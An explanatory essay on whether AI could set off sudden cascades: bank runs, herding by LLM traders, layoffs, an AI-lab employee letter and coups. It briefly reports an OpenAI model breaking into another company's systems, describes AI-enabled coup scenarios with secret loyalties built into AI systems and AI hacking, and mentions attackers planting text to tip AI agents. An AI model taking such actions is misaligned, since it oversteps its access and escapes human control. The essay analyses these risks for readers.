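In 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and falsely reported that Napoleon was dead. Share prices in London rose before anyone discovered the fraud. Danielsson thinks a convincing fake video of a failing bank could now mislead investors worldwide in seconds and start a run before anyone had checked it. Diamond observed that even depositors who know a story is false may withdraw their money if they expect others to believe it.

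AI makes fakes easy to make, but a thousand of them might do less harm than one that everybody sees and knows that everybody else has seen. An attacker's timing may matter more. Danielsson notes that anyone can see from public prices when banks are short of cash, so a patient attacker can wait for a bad week. In June, members of the Financial Stability Board (2026) expressed particular concern that several shocks could hit together.

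Banks can also use AI to respond to panics. *Bank Run, Interrupted* uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to simulate a representative population of depositors. It shows them a viral panic post, then varies what the bank tells them. The study singles out direct, personal messages. One disadvantage of private messages is that they don't show customers what others have heard.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

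In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own evidence to follow the market. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. In this experiment, a share is worth 50 unless something has happened to the company, in which case it is worth 0 or 100. Informed traders see all earlier trades and say what they would do if their private signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, were good and if it were bad. Each of the 32 simulated AI traders was an average of four models from 2024 and early 2025.

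| What traders did | Finance professionals | AI | AI told to make optimal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on good signals and sold on bad ones | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal and did not trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Never traded | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The second column is reassuring and fits other work. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha et al., 2025) found that language models priced an asset near its true value in a market where people reliably produced bubbles.

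However, the AI traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment stayed out of the herd because they mistakenly relied only on their own signals. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Going by its signal alone, the model valued the share at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. But the earlier purchases were evidence too, because 95 percent of the other traders had signals of their own whenever something had happened. Taking all the trades into account, the share was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the best decision was to buy either way.

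When the researchers told the models to make optimal decisions, 47 percent of decisions followed the crowd, and average earnings rose in all three versions of the game. Trading firms will want agents that are instructed this way. In a speech reported by Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that AI trading could make markets either more or less stable, and these experiments don't support a much stronger conclusion.

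Hansen and Lee also coloured the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, that fell to 51 percent, and a quarter of the decisions were plain errors. A person might make the same mistake, but every copy of a model would tend to make it at the same time.

Clear thinking may prevent bubbles without preventing runs. A trader who knows what a share is worth can profit from other people's panic, but a depositor who knows that a bank is sound still loses money by staying if enough others withdraw theirs.

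### Bank runs among language models

A few experiments have put AI systems in that depositor's position. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading models in three games: a bank run, a game in which lenders decide whether to renew a loan, and a crowdfunding campaign. Coordination failed across models. The researchers then changed the agents' commitments, information and incentives. Success depended on enough agents committing before the failure became self-reinforcing, and the same change helped some models much more than others.

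The type of AI matters as well. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares how two kinds of AI decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but withdrew too much when the fund might default. Language models understood the situation better but disagreed about what others would do, which made the result harder to predict. That disagreement is reassuring for anyone worried about everybody using the same model.

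*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation. It models Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed seven weeks later) and a healthy regional bank, with 50 depositors each. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, made every depositor's decisions. In each round it received the bank's figures, the last round's withdrawals and posts from the depositor's contacts. Uninsured depositors withdrew 81 percent of the time and insured ones 35 percent, which is surprisingly high given that their deposits were protected. The two banks that failed in 2023 also failed in the simulation, but this is weak support for the model because the researchers scripted part of their decline and reported only one run of the full language-model version.

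The researchers also switched off links between the simulated banks, running each combination 20 times. First Republic failed in 20 percent of runs when the only link was that the banks shared some customers, and in 5 percent when the only link was that depositors read one another's posts. It failed in 65 percent with both links, and in 85 percent when news of one bank's trouble also raised fears about the other. A supervisor who checked each link separately would have seen much less risk. The same pattern appeared when simple rules replaced the language model, so the result depends more on the connections than on AI.

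### A few stubborn agents

In Centola's naming experiment with people, a committed quarter of the group could change everyone's convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by groups of 24 to 48 copies of one language model. Two agents at a time each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few rounds. Every group settled on one letter. The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter.

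The share of committed agents needed to change the group's letter ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter even with no committed agents. Yet an agent playing its first round picked each letter about equally often. The preference appeared only after agents had interacted with one another, by about the third round, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

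Critics objected that the models might be repeating experiments described in their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agree that more work is needed. Copying could explain why the groups reached a convention, but it would hardly explain tipping points so far from the published figure of 25 percent.

Picking letters is very different from moving deposits, and all four models are now old. Still, if tipping points vary this much between models, a software update could change how easily a market tips without anyone noticing. Ashery and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit tipping by planting text that agents will read. A rumour planted this way could work even if no person believed it.

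### When AI is the news

News about AI can also start a panic. In a cascade, the fall in prices itself makes more people sell. But prices can drop sharply without a cascade when thousands of traders read the same report and separately conclude that a company is worth less.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its value, or about $590 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model close to the best American ones and had reported a very low training cost for an earlier one. If good AI needed fewer chips, Nvidia was worth less. The model had been out for a week and the cost figure for a month, but over the weekend DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and investors could see how much attention it was getting. As with Silicon Valley Bank's losses, people acted on old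 information once they knew that others had it.

The fall in Nvidia's shares was an ordinary repricing, though probably an excessive one, and not a self-fulfilling panic. A lower share price did not stop the company from making or selling chips, so the selling did not bring about what the sellers feared. The shares rose 9 percent the next day.

Software shares fell in the first days of February 2026 after Anthropic released add-ons that let its AI do office work such as reviewing contracts. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, lost about a sixth of its value in a day, and press estimates put the total loss across software, data and financial companies at roughly $285 billion. The add-ons were a modest product. Software shares had already been sliding for months as investors wondered how many subscriptions customers would still need, so the release was more a trigger than a cause.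 The sell-off could have become a real cascade only through lenders. Shares in firms that manage loans to software companies fell too, and a loan fund that lets its investors withdraw can suffer a run much as a bank can.

Bitcoin's fall in December 2026 came closest to a cascade. On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not say which systems were affected, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

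Most of the fall came before this announcement. According to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) ("Fears over AI and encryption hit the crypto world"), which relays reporting by CoinDesk, Bitcoin had dropped to about $41,400 before the statement and rose to $44,600 after it. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster switch to newer encryption. The investor Martin Shkreli then spread a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum ones at the mathematics involved, but OpenAI researchers denied this.

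Part of the fall in bitcoin's price was sensible. Anyone with a bitcoin's private key can spend it. An analyst at Standard Chartered estimated that thieves could steal about two million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, if they learned to calculate private keys from public ones. The bank cut its year-end price forecast from $100,000 to $60,000.

Forced selling made the fall worse. Many traders buy bitcoin with borrowed money, and the exchange sells their holdings automatically once their own stake is nearly gone. A 25 percent fall, about the size of that week's, wipes out the stake of anyone who borrowed three dollars for each dollar of their own. Each forced sale pushes the price towards the next trader's limit, which works like a threshold in Granovetter's crowd, except that nobody has to decide anything. In 24 hours, exchanges closed $3.66 billion of bets on rising prices across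 all cryptocurrencies.

The rebound doesn't prove that panic caused the low price, since the statement also ruled out some of the worst rumours. AI wasn't the only cause of the fall, either. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) put the price at around $46,500 two days after the statement, down 20 percent in a week but over 40 percent since early September. On those figures, more than half of the loss came before the final week.

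### Slowing a panic down

Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that a similar kill switch for AI agents would work. Turning off AI that firms need to function might cause more disruption than the panic. Agents might also learn to anticipate the switch, and anyone who expects a halt has a reason to withdraw before it comes.

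Danielsson and Uthemann would prefer central banks to match the speed of private AI, using their own systems, direct links to those of the banks, and emergency lending that starts automatically. In Diamond's model, fast, certain support stops a run. But banks could take more risk if they knew exactly when the loans would arrive, and Danielsson observes that AI is good at exploiting fixed rules. A central bank can avoid these problems by keeping its terms vague, but then banks' software can't reliably predict when support will come.

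Foster wants regulators to see banks' positions in real time. This would have helped in March 2023, though a leak from such a system could start a run. Limits on individual accounts are simpler. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the broker Robinhood already separates the money customers give to AI agents, caps what the agents can do and includes a kill switch, although customers bear the risk. But caps slow everyone, including people who urgently need their money.

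The Financial Stability Board has settled on 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. The version proposed in June covered governance, the management of AI systems, cyber risk and suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). One firm can carry out most of them by itself, and the board cannot compel any firm to do so. The experiments suggest that regulators would also need to test many firms' agents together. For that, rival banks would have to hand over systems they regard as trade secrets, and someone would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier released a new model.

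## Whether advanced AI could abruptly disrupt jobs and institutions

Employers and ministries move more slowly than depositors in a bank run. A company that wants to replace staff with AI has to buy the software, change its procedures and give notice, and it loses little by acting a month after its rivals. AI could still change an economy or a government enormously without causing a cascade. If ten thousand employers separately conclude that they need fewer clerks, each is responding to the same technology, whose progress a forecaster can follow. The collapses that surprised everyone required three other conditions: people's choices depended on what others chose, many people hid their views or plans, and nobody knew how close the tipping point was.

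### People who were never hired

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the 1.5 million shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

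A fall of 700,000 is a slow decline, about 2 percent in three and a half years. But hiring freezes are easy to overlook. A company that stops hiring and loses 2 percent of its staff each month will be about a fifth smaller after a year, without announcing anything. If other companies also froze hiring, this would slow down, since people rarely resign when nobody else is hiring.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates also rose and companies were undoing a pandemic hiring boom. The figures for beginners are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the wider economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment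 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs held steady.

The best causal evidence comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, and recorded when each bought Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The companies that bought it early had already been hiring faster, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But large companies find it easiest to buy software when an existing contract comes up for review, and the GitHub review schedules predated Copilot. Companies with early review dates therefore tended to get Copilot early for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

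Raymond and Dillon estimate that companies that bought Copilot because of their review date cut technical hiring by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not dismiss more people, and the quarterly drop in hiring equaled less than 0.2 percent of an average company's staff. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that the product reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it.

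These companies cut hiring because they had a new tool, so the study shows that AI can reduce hiring without companies copying each other, but it cannot rule copying out. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to economy-wide shocks, and even companies that never bought Copilot cut monthly hiring from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of their workforce. Some of those companies may have frozen hiring because others had, and the comparison between early and late buyers would not detect this.

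### Do employers copy one another's cuts?

Agarwal and Kolev (2016), in *Strategic Corporate Layoffs*, found that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms, often announce layoffs within days of one another. Some of this clustering is bound to happen by chance. The average company in the index announces layoffs once every five years, or about 100 announcements a year across the index. If the dates were random, another announcement would follow within two trading days more than half the time.

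Layoff announcements cluster more than random dates would, and private companies of similar size don't show the pattern, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. Private companies face the same recessions and interest rates, but they have no share price to protect. Agarwal and Kolev conclude that chief executives put off layoffs in good times because investors would take them as a sign of bad management, then announce them when other bad news provides cover. SMU's *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017) quotes Kolev calling this "a leader-follower situation".

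These executives resemble Kuran's citizens, who show loyalty until enough others stop. An outsider sees confident companies and cannot tell how many have already planned redundancies. But the copying may mostly change when companies cut jobs. A company that would have cut 500 jobs in March might cut them this week instead, leaving the yearly total much the same. Agarwal and Kolev do think the delays make booms and slumps larger.

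When technology companies laid off over 120,000 people in 2022, Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organisations at Stanford, blamed "social contagion" in the business school's *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies*. He may have been right, but many of those companies had over-hired during the pandemic and then faced the same rise in interest rates, so they had reason to cut jobs at the same time even if none was copying the others.

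AI could make companies more likely to copy one another's layoffs if investors start rewarding the cuts instead of penalizing them. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. According to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026), Block's shares rose as much as 25 percent on the news. The economist Anton Korinek told Fortune (2026) that once a few companies start, competition may push others to follow.

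Dorsey also had reason to exaggerate. Block's shares had lost 76 percent of their value in five years, and attributing the cuts to AI sounds better to investors than saying the company had hired too many people. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work, found it hard to imagine a sudden efficiency gain large enough to justify such cuts, according to Quartz. Executives in the older studies hid their plans to cut jobs, and some may now be hiding their reasons, which makes it harder to measure how many jobs AI is replacing.

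Investors may not keep rewarding companies that cut jobs, either. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a study in which 56 percent of companies that announced job cuts saw their shares fall over the following months. That is close to half, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how other companies' shares did. Nine months after Dorsey's forecast, national figures still showed slow hiring rather than mass layoffs.

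### Is there a tipping point in automation?

Two recent models start from the fact that workers are also customers, but only one has a tipping point. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a company automates regardless of what its rivals do. Suppose AI can do a $100 job for $30. The worker who loses the job replaces 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that automated saves $70 and bears only $3.50 of the loss.

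Each company keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into one more task uses up the gain. It ends up automating 1.9 times as many tasks as would be most profitable for the ten companies together. This is bad for everyone, but it isn't a cascade, because no company is waiting for another to act. A forecaster who knew what AI cost could work out how many jobs would be lost.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model wages as a fixed cost and AI fees as a cost that grows with sales, so a human team pays off only if business is good. Suppose a firm in one town pays $400,000 in wages and 20 percent of its sales in AI fees if it keeps a full team, or $100,000 in wages and 40 percent in fees if it automates. Workers spend two-thirds of their wages at the town's other firms, and the owners live elsewhere.

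| Firms that keep their teams | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1,600,000 | $880,000 | $860,000 |
| Half | $1,500,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| None | $1,400,000 | $720,000 | $740,000 |

No firm gains by automating when all the others keep their teams, or by rebuilding its team once all have automated, even though each then earns $140,000 less than when they all had teams. The tipping point comes when half the firms have automated. Because firms reorganise at different times, each has to guess what the town will be like in a year or two. They will rebuild if they expect growth and automate if they expect decline, even if the number of teams at the start is the same.

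Better AI can remove the good outcome, in which firms keep their teams. If an automated firm's fees fall from 40 to 39 percent of sales, firms still keep their teams as long as the others do. At 38 percent, automating is more profitable even if every other firm keeps its team. Once they have all automated, each firm earns $768,000, or $112,000 less than before AI improved. An economist who saw no layoffs at 39 percent would have little reason to expect them at 38 percent.

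The figures in this example are invented, and Banerjee and Wang do not fit their model to data. They find that flexible wages make the trap less likely, and it would disappear if dismissed workers quickly found equally good jobs nearby. Nobody has yet tested which model is closer to the truth. The answer matters for policy because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would work, while Banerjee and Wang think a temporary transfer from automated firms to those that keep their teams would be enough.

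Unemployment can also jump without a tipping point. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market that AI workers enter at 70 percent of a human wage. Their arrival immediately raises unemployment 8.3 percentage points above what it would have been without them, and the gap reaches 9.1 points one period later. It narrows to 2.9 points as firms expand and people find new work, then widens to 4.5 points by the end. The jump is large partly because the simulated AI workers arrive all at once, which is unlikely in practice because companies' purchasing processes would slow adoption.

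### What AI companies' staff think in private

Decisions about how fast to develop AI openly depend on what others do. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

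akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Two years earlier, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees had signed a letter about AI risks, six of them anonymously, and complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

The growth from 13 to over 1,100 can look like hidden opinion coming into the open, and it surprised some well-informed people. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi called it strong evidence that support was greater than he had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, changed his published probabilities in response.

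There are other explanations, though. The organisers worded the statement so that people with very different views could sign. Days earlier, news had come out that an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, which may have changed people's minds rather than freed them to say what they already thought. Signing was also safe. Anthropic's chief executive signed, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some employees may have signed to please their bosses.

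The signatures are a poor measure of general opinion. A count by Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The roughly 96 percent of staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the statement. The list also grew slowly after publication. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had passed 1,200 names by the next day. By early September it had passed 1,300, a rise of about 15 percent in six weeks. If thousands had been waiting for others to sign first, it should have grown faster. Any cascade probably happened before publication, while the organisers were collecting names.

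John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge helps only if each company would slow down provided the others did. Companies like that have thresholds, so a believable joint commitment could move them all at once. If each would rather race even when the others had stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge won't help and only enforcement would work. The employers in Banerjee and Wang's paper are in the first situation, and those in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper are in the second.

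Events since July fit either reading, because public positions changed within four months but the rules have not. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated safety incidents. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to the newsletter Transformer, but none had become law.

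Even less is known about what officials think. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI with the White House, but he did not say how officials had responded. Government staff have no equivalent of the July list, so a sudden policy change in Washington would surprise outsiders more than one in San Francisco.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, and fall when those people stop obeying. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence has protected people from tyranny, and that AI could remove it. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems. Or a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use them to plan a takeover or hack other people's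 computers.

The soldier's bet from the earlier section shows how this might work. Suppose a government's security forces have 1,000 jobs, and the government falls if 400 of them go undone. When people hold all the jobs, 40 percent must desert to bring it down. If AI does 300, 400 of the remaining 700 people must desert, or 57 percent. If AI does more than 600, the government survives even if everybody deserts.

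With the odds used in that section, the whole force deserts if the share needed is below 60 percent, and nobody does if it is above. Raising the share of jobs done by AI from 30 to 35 percent is therefore enough to go from everyone deserting to nobody deserting. A single equipment order could make such a government safe from its own soldiers, long before machines outnumbered them. Outsiders would probably miss the change, since nobody was deserting beforehand either.

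*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower disruption. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, people gradually lose the power to object by withholding their cooperation, even though each replacement may be sensible and no one need plan a coup. Similarly, rulers funded by oil already depend less on taxpayers.

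The main weakness of both arguments is that no ruler is known to have survived a mass desertion by replacing the soldiers with machines. An AI force would also need technicians, electricity, chips and probably a foreign supplier. Afghanistan's air force, for example, lost most of its American-contracted mechanics in the months before the government fell. The ruler would depend on fewer people, but each would have more power over him. If every machine guard ran the same model, one flaw or one order could also disable the whole force at once.

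Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several developers. Using several developers would restore some of the old uncertainty about who will obey coup plotters.

### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect AI to disrupt jobs and institutions quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They distinguish progress in AI itself from its use in products and from the changes organisations must make to benefit from it, and they think these organisational changes set the pace. Their argument doesn't require AI to improve slowly, so the advances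 of 2026 do not refute it.

In Raymond and Dillon's sample, 62 percent of companies had bought Copilot by mid-2025, two and a half years after its launch. They adopted it much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but total technical employment had not visibly changed. Companies also review their contracts on different dates, which spreads out their decisions and makes a cascade less likely. A supplier could bypass this delay by sending a better model to existing customers in an ordinary update.

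Google DeepMind has provided evidence that AI progress may be steadier than many people think. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI is helping but the work is getting harder.

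On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. DeepMind described its own research, so the two findings may both be right. Still, one lab's speed-up is weak evidence for a forecast about the world, and a company has commercial reasons to describe its progress in a particular way.

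Even if the AI Futures Project is right about AI capabilities, how fast offices and ministries change will also depend on why organisations are slow to adopt AI. A hospital that has to rewrite its procedures and train its staff will take years whatever other hospitals do, so change across many such hospitals will be gradual. A law firm may have the software ready but hold back because no large rival has let AI review contracts without a lawyer and no insurer has agreed to cover the mistakes. Even after ten years of slow adoption, many such firms could follow quickly once two big firms and an insurer go first. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change is strong for organisations like the hospital and weaker for those like the law firm, and few adoption statistics separate the two.

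### Five outages in a week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a connection, perhaps an attack by AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

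Unconnected events cluster more often than people expect. Suppose outages large enough to make the national news happen at random, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week is about one in six over a year and about 60 percent over five years. After the first two or three outages, reporters also start looking for more, so a failure that would have been a local story gets reported as the next in a series.

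The outages may have had a partly shared cause. AI has found many flaws in existing software, and organisations are hurrying to install fixes, which can themselves break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such fixes. A shared cause alone would not make the outages a cascade, in which one failure makes the next more likely, for instance because the bank relied on the software that had just gone down. Investigators could trace such a link, but nobody has reported finding one.

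The same caution applies to layoffs. If ten companies cut staff in one month, they may be copying one another or responding to the same rise in interest rates, or the timing may be a coincidence.

### How to look for hidden fragility

Anonymous surveys could measure whether employers are waiting for one another. A researcher could ask managers how many beginners they plan to hire next year, how many they think their rivals will hire, and how their own plans would change if half of those rivals stopped hiring beginners. The last answer would roughly measure each manager's threshold, which ordinary business confidence surveys leave out. A large gap between what managers plan and what they believe others plan, like the gap among Saudi husbands, would be a warning.

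AI companies' staff could answer similar questions about slowing down, including people who would never sign a public letter. But staff surveys can mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section* criticised Anthropic for relying on one in its February 2026 risk report. The evaluators thought the survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Asking staff what they have done, such as whether they have kept quiet about a concern in the past month, would probably work better than asking how dangerous they think AI is.

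Stress tests suit institutions better than surveys do. A ministry could switch off its AI supplier for a day and record which services stopped. An army could estimate how many of its tasks would still get done if half its people refused an order. A parliament could ask for that number before approving the next purchase. If the number rises every year, the check that Davidson and colleagues describe is weakening. A town with a few large employers could estimate how far local sales would fall if they all stopped hiring in the same quarter.

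For jobs, the first sign to watch for is a rise in dismissals alongside the hiring freeze, especially at companies that have not bought AI themselves. Forecasters can also commit in advance to conditional forecasts. Suppose a large company cuts a third of its staff, credits AI and sees its shares rise. If its 20 listed rivals each announce layoffs about once every five years, about one would be expected to do so in the next three months by chance. Five or more would do so only about four times in a thousand. If five did, forecasters would then check whether private companies in the same business had made similar cuts, since an industry slump would affect them too but they have no public share price to raise.
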